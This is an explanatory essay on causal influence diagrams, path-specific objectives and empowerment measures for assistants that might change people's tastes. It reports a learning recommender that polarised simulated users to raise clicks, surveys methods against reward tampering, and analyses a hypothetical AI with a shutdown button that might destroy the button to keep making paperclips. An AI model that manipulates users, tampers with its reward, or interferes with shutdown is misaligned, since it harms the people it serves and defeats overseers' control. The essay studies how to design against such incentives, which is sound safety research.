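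Whether a causal influence diagram shows an incentive can depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey considers a system that learns to estimate the total reward each action will lead to, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward itself, the future state of the world lies on a path to it. If the modeller treats only the final step as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the future state has no arrow to the utility, and the criterion rules out an incentive to control that state. Both diagrams describe the same system with the same behaviour, so drawing the second would do very little to prove that an assistant has no incentive to change people.

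### Incentive, influence and intention

An assistant can influence someone without any incentive to do so. In the recommender example, suppose the user had originally clicked on 55% of political posts and 50% of recipes. A system scored on predicted clicks would still show political posts and the user would still become angrier, but the anger would no longer raise its score. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable at least some minimum distance from its value under a baseline policy. A diagram can admit an impact incentive only if both the variable and the utility are downstream of the decision, but there doesn't need to be a path from one to the other. The assistant could therefore still influence the person as a side effect even if every arrow out of Z were removed from its diagram.

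Conversely, a system can have an incentive that it never learns to act on. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering with a user "learnable" if influencing the user's interests would increase the expected reward. They say a system "exploits" tampering only if the same training would have produced different behavior in a world where recommendations couldn't change people's interests.

Researchers trained a simple learning algorithm to make a series of 30 recommendations to simulated users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users became more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing posts from the other side. With left-wing users, the algorithm first tested their tastes, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, to make them click on more left-wing posts later. It tampered with every type of user except the centrist. Because the researchers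 had built this polarization into the simulation, the experiment is evidence that an algorithm can find such a strategy, but not that the strategy would work on real people.

Intention depends on why the agent acted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) tests for it by fixing a variable at the value the agent's action would give it, then checking whether some alternative action becomes at least as good by the agent's own standards. If so, the agent acted to affect that variable. When several variables matter, the test applies to the smallest set that passes. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one doesn't intend to kill the one, because they would have pulled the lever even if that person were going to survive. In the kitchen example, if the person's tastes were going to become varied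 anyway, silence would score the same 2 bits as persuasion. An assistant that knows this and chooses persuasion therefore intends to change the person's tastes.

Whether the assistant intends an effect can depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the assistant makes a person bored with pasta so that they will vary their dinners, and the person also enjoys their meals less. If boredom and lost enjoyment are separate nodes, the assistant intends only the boredom, because the score doesn't depend on enjoyment. If the modeller combines them in a single node, the assistant intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where a person's body stops the trolley. Whether the agent intends the death depends on whether being hit and dying are separate variables.

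Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition so that agents can't intend outcomes they believe they can't influence. They also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The two can still differ in a particular case, because an instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies, whereas intention concerns the policy the agent chose and what it believed. For example, an assistant might learn by trial and error that a certain remark at dinner raises its score, without having any model of the person's tastes. It would be influencing those tastes, and might have an incentive to, but on this definition it wouldn't intend to.

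Since it is hard to find out what a trained system believes, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intention, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. That fits an intention to get the user help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but the test, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. To use the test on an empowering assistant, researchers would have to guarantee the change in the person's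 tastes without altering anything else the assistant responds to.

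## Path-specific objectives and how they are computed

Four of the six paths in the assistant's diagram pass through the person's internal state. An objective that counted only the other two would leave the assistant a reason to repair the stove but no reason to talk the person out of pasta. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) define objectives of this kind for agents in general in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, and prove that they remove the instrumental control incentive on whatever part of the world the designer wants to protect.

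Unlike an agent penalized for changing things, an agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to influence the protected part or to keep it as it is.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part delicate state. A state is delicate when it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They give five reasons why a state may be hard to reward:

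- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down. Few people would want a company to decide which political views its recommender should produce.
- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the code that computes the reward, an agent that alters the code can also remove the penalty for altering it.
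- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move the price of a share could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want a division of labour, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

The first two apply most clearly to preferences and habits. Beliefs are a partial exception, because true beliefs are usually better than false ones. But an assistant would have to know what the person believes before anyone could reward it for improving those beliefs.

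The designer has to remove the path through the delicate state, in addition to leaving that state out of the reward function. The recommender had an incentive to change opinions even though its reward depended only on clicks.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful when the agent isn't trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but wouldn't slow down a thief. Their method is meant for states protected in this way, which are fairly safe from accidents but not from an agent with an incentive to change them.

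### The effect along one path

The mathematics comes from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. One of his examples has three variables. A drug treats a disease but causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. Suppose that 20% of patients take aspirin without the drug and 60% take it with the drug, and that recovery rates are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

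| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 50% | 80% |

If aspirin use and recovery have no other causes in common, the overall recovery rates are

without the drug: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

with the drug: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%

The total effect is 36 percentage points. To isolate the part that does not pass through aspirin, we imagine giving everyone the drug while each patient takes only the aspirin they would have taken without it:

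0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

The direct effect is therefore 24 points. To compute the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but let patients take as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. The recovery rate is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%, a gain of 4 points.

These add up to 28 points, not 36. The missing 8 come from patients who take aspirin because of the drug and do especially well on the two together. Neither path produces that benefit alone, so an objective that counts only the direct path leaves it out. An assistant scored this way would get no credit for buying spices that become useful only once it has taught the person to make curry.

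Pearl distinguishes this from fixing everyone's aspirin at the same level, which would give a direct effect of 20 points if nobody took aspirin and 40 if everybody did. His version answers a question the manufacturer might ask, which is whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would give the wrong answer, because patients would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes.

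The method extends to larger graphs, where the modeller chooses which arrows count. An arrow that counts carries the current value of the node it leaves, and any other arrow carries the value that node would have had under a default action. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the action switches from the default to the alternative in this altered model. One node can therefore transmit two different values at once, as in the calculation of the direct effect, where the drug's arrow to recovery carried "treated" while its arrow to aspirin carried "untreated".

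### The objective and Proposition 1

Farquhar and colleagues apply this to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each time t, the world has an environment state Sₜ and a delicate state Zₜ. The agent takes an action, and the next value of each state can depend on both current states and on the action. Rewards can depend on all of these too.

The designer defines the objective for one action by choosing a subgraph, a default action d₀, and a policy π for all later steps. The subgraph here contains every arrow except those that, from time t onwards, run into the delicate state from the agent's actions or the environment state. The policy is normally the one the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing π in advance leaves only one decision to evaluate, so the graphical criterion for single decisions applies.

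The path-specific objective for an action d is the effect on total reward, within this subgraph, of taking d instead of d₀. Proposition 1 gives a simpler form:

path-specific objective for d = U(d, π, Z_d₀) − U(d₀, π)

Here U is total reward, and Z_d₀ is the whole series of values the delicate state would have had if the agent had taken the default action.

We can derive this by following the altered model forward in time. The next delicate state, Zₜ₊₁, normally depends on Sₜ, Zₜ and the action. The agent's current action doesn't affect Sₜ or Zₜ. The objective excludes the arrow from the action to Zₜ₊₁, so the altered model replaces the action with d₀ along that arrow, and Zₜ₊₁ takes the value it would have had under d₀.

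Zₜ₊₂ depends on Zₜ₊₁, which already has its default value. It also depends on Sₜ₊₁ and the agent's next action, but the arrows from those two variables don't count, so they carry default values. Zₜ₊₂ therefore has its default value too, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The path-specific effect includes all the arrows into the environment state and the rewards. These variables respond normally to d, except that the delicate state affecting them is set to the value it would have under d₀. Total reward is then U(d, π, Z_d₀). The path-specific effect subtracts the reward under d₀, but that amount is the same for every d, so it doesn't change which action is best.

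The agent chooses as an ordinary agent would in a world where its actions couldn't affect Z. No path in the subgraph leads from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The action may still change Z in the real world as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives to influence more broadly, including some cases that this literature would call accidental side effects. Under that definition, Proposition 1 rules out one kind of incentive but may leave others.

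### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns a small reward. The short route earns a large reward, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
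|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Reward 0, person goes into the river | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and scores 10. Subtracting 11 for barging, which the designers didn't know to do, would give a corrected return of −1. The example is meant to represent cases where designers couldn't write a suitable penalty, although they could easily add one in a world this small.

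The path-specific agent evaluates its actions as if the person will stay where they are now. When the person is on the path, the agent therefore calculates that the short way is never worth taking and that barging won't open it. It takes the long way and scores 1, with or without the correction.

Based on the table alone, though, barging and then taking the long way would also score 1. A small penalty for delay breaks the tie, but the objective itself doesn't penalize pushing people into rivers.

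Farquhar and colleagues then make the agent choose at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. When it does, the person really is in the river at the next step, and the agent takes that as given and goes the short way. It scores 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after correction.

These figures fit a random action that is equally likely to be either of the two moves that have any effect. The agent then barges by accident 5% of the time. After an accident it expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55, so its overall average is

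0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9.55 ≈ 1.43

The penalty for barging lowers the average by 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, to about 0.88. An agent that always took the long way after an accident would average 1 before the correction and only 0.45 after it.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage in many cases, since the agent adapts to a change it had no motive to cause. It's also a little chilling, because the agent walks past someone in a river to get an ice cream. Even if the table had an action for pulling the person out, the agent would have no reason to take it.

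The same indifference applies to influence that everyone would welcome. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two simple games by cutting the arrow from one agent's decision to another's. In one game, the first agent could earn utility only by influencing the second. With the arrow cut, the first agent learned nothing, and the second received no information about a variable that only the first could see.

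### Why experiments aren't enough

Proposition 1 requires the value that Z would have had if the agent had acted differently, which nobody can observe directly. As Pearl explains for the drug, we would have to test the same patients with and without treatment to learn how much aspirin each would take in each case, and we can seldom do that.

We can often avoid the problem for a single step. One trial could measure how much aspirin untreated patients take, and another the recovery rate for each combination of drug and aspirin. Combining their results gives the 56% above if the people who take aspirin without the drug don't respond differently from everyone else, or if we can measure and adjust for whatever makes them differ.

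Pearl left open which other path-specific effects researchers can calculate from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the answer. An effect is not identifiable, meaning that no set of experiments on the variables in the diagram determines it, if there is an intermediate node R such that:

- a path that counts leads from the action to R;
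- a path that counts leads from R to the outcome; and
- a path that does not count also leads from R to the outcome.

R is called a recanting witness because it must take the value it would have under one action by the agent along one path, and the value it would have under a different action along the other. If the diagram has no such node and its random terms are independent, experiments are enough to estimate the path-specific effect.

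Avin and colleagues give a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness for the effect of AZT with antibiotic use held at its default. In their diagram, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers can identify the effect of AZT with painkiller use held at its default.

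Farquhar and colleagues restate the criterion with an extra "no", so that an effect would be unidentifiable when there is *no* such node. This is evidently a slip, because their next example, the environment state after the first step, is a recanting witness in the original sense, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also restates the criterion without the extra "no".

An assistant will run into this problem almost everywhere. For example, the new pot is a recanting witness because it affects dinner both directly and by making the person want to cook, and only the direct effect counts toward the objective.

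In a proof, Avin and colleagues construct two models that give identical results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. The table adapts their numbers to an assistant that might rearrange the kitchen cupboards. It shows whether the cook can find the pot in each of three equally common kinds of household.

| Household | Model 1, left alone | Model 1, rearranged | Model 2, left alone | Model 2, rearranged |
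|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, cooks feel confident exactly when they can find the pot, unless someone intervenes on their confidence. Cooks who have the pot or feel confident always make dinner, and those with neither make it half the time.

In both models, an experimenter would find that two thirds of cooks can find the pot if the assistant leaves the cupboards alone, and one third can if it rearranges them. Handing people the pot or changing their confidence would also give the same results in both models, because the rule for making dinner is the same. The models differ only in which households would find the pot under both arrangements, which the experimenter can't observe because no household can have both arrangements at once.

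Now suppose that confidence is the delicate state and leaving the cupboards alone is the default. To score rearranging, we combine the pot each cook would have after rearranging with the confidence they would have had if the cupboards had been left alone. In Model 1, the first household finds the pot and the other two keep their confidence, so everyone makes dinner. In Model 2, the third household has neither the pot nor confidence, so the overall rate is 5/6. Leaving the cupboards alone gives a rate of 5/6 in both models, so the path-specific effect of rearranging is 1/6 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2.

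Rearranging the cupboards actually lowers the rate of dinners from 5/6 to 2/3 in both models. But in Model 1, an assistant that maximized the path-specific objective would still rearrange them, because the objective would count dinners that depend on confidence the rearrangement had destroyed. A path-specific objective can therefore favour an action that makes people worse off by the designer's own measure, if the harm comes through the part of the world the objective leaves out.

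### What a simulator adds

A simulator can run the same household twice, which an experimenter can't do. The designer first runs the default action and records the delicate state at every step. They then restart with the same random numbers, try the other action, and overwrite the delicate state with the recorded values. The total reward in the second run is exactly U(d, π, Z_d₀).

This resolves the question only within the simulator. A simulator built on Model 1 would give 1/6, and one built on Model 2 would give zero. No experimental data could show which model to use, so the designer needs a further assumption to choose between them.

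Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, compare causal models that make stronger and weaker assumptions of this kind. One possible assumption is that a cook's chance of finding the pot after rearrangement doesn't depend on whether they would have found it before. The chance that the cook would find it neither before nor after is then 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, the rate of dinners is 8/9, and the path-specific effect is 1/18. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can build such an assumption into a simulated environment, but it may not hold in a real kitchen.

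They also point out that a poor estimate of the default delicate state doesn't restore the incentive. They suggest several estimates, from simulating a trusted policy to freezing the state at its present value, and each removes the incentive as long as the value substituted for Z doesn't depend on the agent's action. So an assistant with a bad model of someone's tastes might give the wrong kind of help, but it would still gain nothing by changing those tastes.

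Another option is to choose an action that actually avoids the path. Pearl mentions a firm that considers concealing a decision from a competitor. A concealed decision has its effect without the competitor's reaction, and the firm could measure that effect by concealing some decisions and announcing others. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a related idea, in which direct effects don't require counterfactuals about the intermediate variable. Concealment might work for an assistant that can repair a stove without anyone noticing, but much of what assistants do is visible to the people they help.

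### Earlier versions of the idea

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already proposed that an AI might maximize an outcome while ignoring whatever influence it has through one variable. The post credits Chris Olah with the original idea. In its formula, B is the variable to ignore and C is the outcome. The formula draws one action to determine B and a separate action to determine C, with B held fixed:

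v(p, q) = expected value of U(C), where A ~ p, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ q and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

Both p and q are probability distributions over actions. The agent's behaviour p is optimal if no q scores higher than p. The agent's own behaviour provides the default, so the definition has no separate default action.

Taylor applies this to an AI with a shutdown button. The AI's utility depends on B, which records whether anyone has pressed the button.

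| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by a human | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. For example, if the AI always makes ten paperclips, someone always presses the button, in which case the AI would do better to shut down at once. The only solution is for the AI to randomize, shutting down or making ten paperclips with equal probability. Each of these actions then scores 5 by the formula, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it, so the AI has no incentive to interfere with the button, as intended.

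But its actual utility is always zero, because it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips only when somebody has. As with the cupboards, the formula counts utility from combinations that never occur.

A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested using a separate, fixed distribution of actions to determine B, an approach closer to the default action of Farquhar and colleagues. A commenter on the reply objected that the default might have little to do with what the AI actually does. If the default is to act at random, and nobody would press the button in response, then the AI is certain that nobody will press it and never checks.

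Another commenter found a loophole in formulas that condition on the button being unpressed. Suppose the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges to press the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the formula overvalues buying the ticket. This happens only if the formula treats the button as an observation. If it sets the button by intervention, as both Taylor and Farquhar and colleagues do, the odds of winning don't change.

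The first commenter also worried that if the AI's assumption about B were updated as evidence came in, an AI that could modify itself might prefer to lock in its current assumption. The path-specific agent by the river changes its assumptions in much the same way, since it plans as if the person is on the path until that person is in the water.

Taylor's later examples have several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues go further by letting the delicate state and the rest of the world affect each other over time. *Human Control* (2023) describes Taylor's proposal as a special case of a path-specific objective, one that blocks the path from the AI's action to the shutdown instruction.

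### Reward tampering

Farquhar and colleagues also show that several existing methods amount to path-specific objectives. Most of them are meant to prevent reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For these methods, the delicate state is the reward process.

One method, current-reward-function optimization, scores future events with the agent's present reward function, even if the agent later changes that function. This holds Z at its present value, just as scoring a recommender on its users' original opinions does. Another method uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed some other policy. A related requirement, uninfluenceability, is that the agent's actions can't affect what it learns about its reward function.

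In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and receives a reward for another drawn from the same policy. An action that corrupts the supervisor's judgment therefore doesn't receive the inflated rating.

Context swapping, a method designed for recommenders, moves each learning system to a different group of users at every step, so the users it has changed pass to another system. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a restricted version of their approach. Each system returns to the same group every few steps, so the method weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it.

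*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes paths according to time instead of subject matter. Its agent maximizes the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the current step. The paper uses the same graphical criterion to show that the agent has a control incentive on the state its action immediately produces, but not on any later state or reward. An assistant trained this way would have no incentive to influence what a person's tastes will be next month. It would also have no incentive to keep the stove working until then, unless the overseer's approval took the stove into account.

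According to Farquhar and colleagues, the methods they reinterpret are safe only if the delicate state is stable, a condition that earlier researchers had not acknowledged. Researchers who study reward tampering also often assume that the delicate state doesn't affect the rest of the world. That may be reasonable for a file that stores a reward function, but not for a person's tastes, as the example of the stale spices showed.

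## An empowerment objective that credits only the environment

Proposition 1 holds for any total reward, so a designer can use a measure of the person's empowerment as the reward. No published system appears to do this. The formulas and scores below therefore come from working through the definitions, not from experiments.

Write E(s, z) for the empowerment, on any of the three measures, of a person with internal state z in surroundings s. The assistant takes an action d, the person then acts, and the assistant receives the score for the position the person ends up in. Let Z_d be the internal state that follows d. Let S′(d, z) be the surroundings after the assistant has taken d and a person with internal state z has acted. An ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant chooses the d with the highest average value of

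ordinary objective: E(S′(d, Z_d), Z_d)

Z_d appears twice because the person's mind affects the score in two ways. It affects what the person does to their surroundings, and it affects how much empowerment those surroundings give them. The designer can replace one or both with Z_d₀, the internal state that would have followed the default action d₀:

scoring-only cut: E(S′(d, Z_d), Z_d₀)

full cut: E(S′(d, Z_d₀), Z_d₀)

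The full cut is the objective that Proposition 1 gives when total reward is empowerment.

Both cuts combine things that would never occur together, as with the drug and the aspirin. The scoring-only cut measures how empowered the person would be if they had their old mind in the surroundings they changed with their new one.

### A persuaded person still changes the surroundings

The scoring-only cut closes the two paths in the assistant's diagram that end with an arrow from the internal state to the score. Two other paths remain open, and both run from the person's mind to their action, then to the surroundings and the score.

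Suppose someone lives in a village with four kinds of job and is reluctant to leave. A nearby city has sixteen kinds. If we count only the choice of job, the person's channel capacity is 2 bits in the village and 4 bits in the city. Left alone, they have a 10% chance of moving, so their average score is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 bits

The assistant could spend a month telling the person how dull the village is, which would raise the chance of moving to 70% and the average score to 3.4 bits. The scoring-only cut doesn't prevent this. It fixes the person's tastes in the score, but channel capacity doesn't depend on those tastes, so the assistant still gains 1.2 bits by persuading them. With the full cut, the score is 2.2 bits whether or not the assistant says anything, because the calculation uses the choice that the reluctant person would have made.

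The ordinary objective and the scoring-only cut would reward the assistant equally whether the person was happy or miserable in the city.

If the person's mind had no effect on the surroundings, S′(d, Z_d) and S′(d, Z_d₀) would be the same, and so would the two cuts. This assumption holds in Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, where the user's influenced opinions affect only clicks. Their fixed preference model is a scoring-only cut, which is enough in that diagram.

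Scoring a recommender on its users' original preferences would not always remove the incentive to change them. In a simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, people who click on an article become more loyal to the service, and loyal users visit more often. Preferences therefore affect who visits as well as what they click. The system could still raise its score by changing some users' preferences, if that brought back more of the users whose original preferences were easy to satisfy.

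The assumption is never reasonable for an empowering assistant. A person whose mind had no effect on their surroundings would never act on what they wanted or believed, so there would be little point in giving them more options.

The scoring-only cut would also be enough if the assistant were scored before the person acted and ignored everything afterwards, because the surroundings would then depend only on what the assistant had done. But the assistant would then ignore any help that benefits the person only after they have done something with it.

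If the objective sums scores over time, the designer has to apply the full cut at every step. The calculation must use the person's default internal states both for what they do between one score and the next and for the hypothetical choices in the mutual information formula. If either used the internal states that result from persuasion, the assistant would again have a reason to persuade.

### The kitchen with a fifth dish

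When the assistant persuaded the person in the kitchen to choose each dish equally often, the person's effective empowerment for a single dinner rose from 0.85 bits to 2 bits. With either cut, this adds nothing to the assistant's score that evening, because the score is still based on the person's old habit.

The cuts give different results over a longer period. Suppose the curry spices go stale within a month unless the person cooks curry often enough to keep buying them. The person doesn't check the spices in the meantime, and if they want curry but find the spices stale, they make pasta. The table gives effective empowerment, in bits, for one dinner a month from now.

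| What the assistant does | Ordinary objective | Scoring-only cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Persuades the person to choose each dish equally often | 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Replaces the spices | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The ordinary objective strongly favours persuasion. The scoring-only cut rates persuasion and replacing the spices equally, because the persuaded person buys fresh spices themselves, so an assistant that finds persuasion easier would choose it. Only the full cut favours replacing the spices.

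Now suppose the kitchen has a locked cupboard with everything the person needs to make risotto, and the assistant has the key. Unlocking it adds a fifth dish, which raises channel capacity by

log₂ 5 − log₂ 4 ≈ 0.32 bits

Goal-attainment power rises by the same amount if the person would reliably make risotto whenever they wanted it.

The change in effective empowerment depends on how often the fixed habit picks risotto. If the model of the person contains only the four old dishes, the answer is never, and unlocking the cupboard adds nothing. If the model moves 0.05 of probability from pasta to risotto, effective empowerment becomes

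−0.80 log₂ 0.80 − 4 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.12 bits

which is a gain of about 0.27 bits.

The 0.05 is a guess. If the model moved 0.01 from pasta instead, the gain would be 0.08 bits, and if it moved 0.10, the gain would be 0.44. We cannot tell which figure is right from any record of what the person cooked while the cupboard was locked.

The gain also depends on which dish loses the probability. If the person made risotto on the evenings when they would otherwise have made curry, they would still cook four dishes with the same frequencies as before, and the gain would be zero. So part of the credit for adding an option comes from the person cooking pasta less often. The full cut stops the assistant from earning that credit by persuasion, but the modeller can still grant it by assuming that risotto replaces pasta.

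### A cupboard that nobody knows is open

The fifth dish poses a more serious problem. The person believes the cupboard is locked, and they can't use it until they notice that it isn't. Noticing would change their beliefs, but the full cut holds beliefs at their default values because they are part of the internal state. The score is therefore computed for someone who never tries the unlocked door. Their effective empowerment doesn't change. If the model lets their beliefs guide what they do, their goal-attainment power doesn't change either, because their chance of making risotto is still zero.

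The same problem can affect the repaired stove, the earlier example of a path that doesn't pass through the person's mind. If the assistant had taken the default action, the stove would have stayed broken and the person would have known it. The full cut keeps that belief even though the stove now works. If the person tries to cook only when they think the stove works, they won't use it, and the objective gives the repair no credit.

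The assistant did get some credit for replacing the spices, because the person expected to find fresh spices and went to the cupboard as usual. An assistant with a full cut therefore has a reason to maintain what people already rely on, but little reason to give them anything new. That would suit a caretaker, but people usually hope for more from an empowering assistant.

An assistant with this objective also has no reason to communicate. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham show that a robot maximizing their measure will sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys an order, in case the order was a mistake. In one example, the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, and the robot's best policy is to ask once. By their formula, asking raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they meant from 0.89 to 0.96. They also show that the robot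 will make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

The question and the commitment both depend on what the person learns. If the full cut is taken literally, the person in the calculation never hears the question or learns of the commitment, so the assistant gains nothing from either. This removes the assistant's incentive to tell people anything, and with it the incentive to manipulate them.

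The designer might try a smaller cut, which blocks the assistant's direct effect on the mind but lets the surroundings affect it normally. The person would then notice the open cupboard, but also any leaflet the assistant left about the dangers of pasta. The assistant could persuade entirely through leaflets and screens, so the full cut has to block the effect of the surroundings too.

### Scoring by channel capacity

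One fix is to keep the full cut and measure empowerment by channel capacity. Capacity is the maximum over every possible way of choosing, and the best way uses an open cupboard whether or not the person knows it is open. Unlocking the cupboard therefore earns 0.32 bits, and repairing the stove also earns credit.

The designer still needs the full cut, not just the scoring-only one, as the move to the city showed. But the designer can now score a given set of surroundings without modeling the person's habits or guessing how often they would make risotto.

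The drawback is that this repair credits the assistant for unlocking the cupboard but gives it no reason to tell the person. The assistant could unlock a hundred cupboards at night, each with a different dish inside, and raise the person's capacity to log₂ 104, or about 6.7 bits, while the person kept eating pasta because they didn't know about the other dishes. Heitzig and Potham say that a robot maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation or make commitments, because the measure takes no account of people's mistakes or beliefs.

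### Letting observation count as part of the environment

The other approach holds the person's tastes and habits at their default values but lets the person see their surroundings. In the diagram, observation becomes part of the arrow that runs directly from the surroundings to the person's action, bypassing the internal state. Heitzig and Potham's model already works much like this. The modelled person's behaviour depends on their goal and the state of the world, so they respond to a cupboard as soon as it is open.

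The real person might not. If the model simply assumes that people notice everything, an assistant that opens the cupboard in secret scores as well as one that leaves the door ajar. The modeller could instead include a chance of noticing. Suppose someone who wants risotto has a 50% chance of finding that the cupboard is open. With ζ = 2, their goal-attainment power is

log₂(4 + 0.5²) ≈ 2.09 bits

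The assistant then earns 0.09 bits for unlocking the cupboard and another 0.23 bits for making sure the person finds out. This gives it a modest incentive to be open about its help, which neither the full cut nor channel capacity provides.

However, what people see also affects what they choose. Suppose the assistant moves the pasta to the top shelf and puts the ingredients for the other three dishes at eye level. The person now cooks pasta on 70% of evenings and each of the others on 10%. Effective empowerment rises by 0.51 bits, from 0.85 to 1.36. This is nearly twice the gain from adding a new dish, even though the person has no more options than before. If observation counts as part of the environment, the full cut no longer removes the assistant's incentive to rearrange the shelves this way.

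Goal-attainment power is less vulnerable because the person can still reach the top shelf when they want pasta. Moving the pasta wouldn't affect the assistant's reward unless it changed people's chances of cooking what they set out to cook. Letting observation count therefore seems a much better fix for goal-attainment power than for effective empowerment.

### Deciding which beliefs may change

A designer could also divide the internal state, so that beliefs respond to the assistant's actions while preferences and habits keep their default values. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) explains why such divisions need care, using the example of an AI that selects a player's opponent in a game. The match may also teach the player more about the game. The result of holding one variable at its original value depends on which other variables we leave unchanged, so the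 paper adds the player's knowledge to the diagram as a separate variable.

In the kitchen example, this division would produce a person who knows what the real person has learned but wants what they would have wanted otherwise. Such a person may be hard to imagine. Someone who tastes risotto learns what it is like and may also start to want it, and it isn't obvious how to keep the first change and undo the second. The division also allows lies again. An assistant could tell the person that pasta causes gout, and they would vary their dinners without any change in their preferences.

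To prevent this, the designer could calculate the permitted beliefs from the surroundings rather than from the person's mind. In the score, the person believes the cupboard is open exactly when it is. The designer lists the facts that work this way, such as whether a door is locked, whether the stove works and what is in stock. The height of the pasta is not on the list, so moving the pasta earns nothing, and neither does the remark about gout. The designer must also decide in advance how the fixed habits respond when a new dish becomes available, and how the assistant presents the dish must not affect that rule.

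For a kitchen, this is probably the best of the repairs, particularly with goal-attainment power, which doesn't require guessing how often the person will make risotto. The assistant gets credit for opening the cupboard and has nothing to gain by changing the person's tastes. But someone has to write the list, which is feasible for locks and stoves and much less so for an assistant that helps people with their careers or marriages, where the most useful fact is often what another person thinks. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an online essay, makes the general point that no one has found a principled line between informing people and manipulating them, and applies it to AIs meant to empower people.

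Another problem with the list is that if the score assumes people know every listed fact, the assistant again has no reason to tell them. Including a chance that people notice each fact would restore that reason, but the modeller would then have to specify how the chance depends on what the assistant does. Both putting a notice on the cupboard door and waking the person at night to tell them about the risotto would raise it.

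### What existing systems hold fixed

Several published methods leave some of the person's behavior out of the score, mostly for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Du and colleagues computed their variance bonus for Lunar Lander from random continuations of the game, so the player's habits don't affect the score for a given position. This resembles a scoring-only cut, but the player still helps determine which positions the craft reaches, so a copilot that could change how people play might still raise its score by doing so.

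*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how much influence a bystander loses under a trained assistant compared with a reference policy, which is something like a default policy. But it measures the total loss across all paths and doesn't hold the bystander's mind fixed.

Ellis and colleagues compute their training scores from stored text. This comes closer to holding the whole person fixed, and it also means that training can't reward the assistant for anything a programmer would do with its help.

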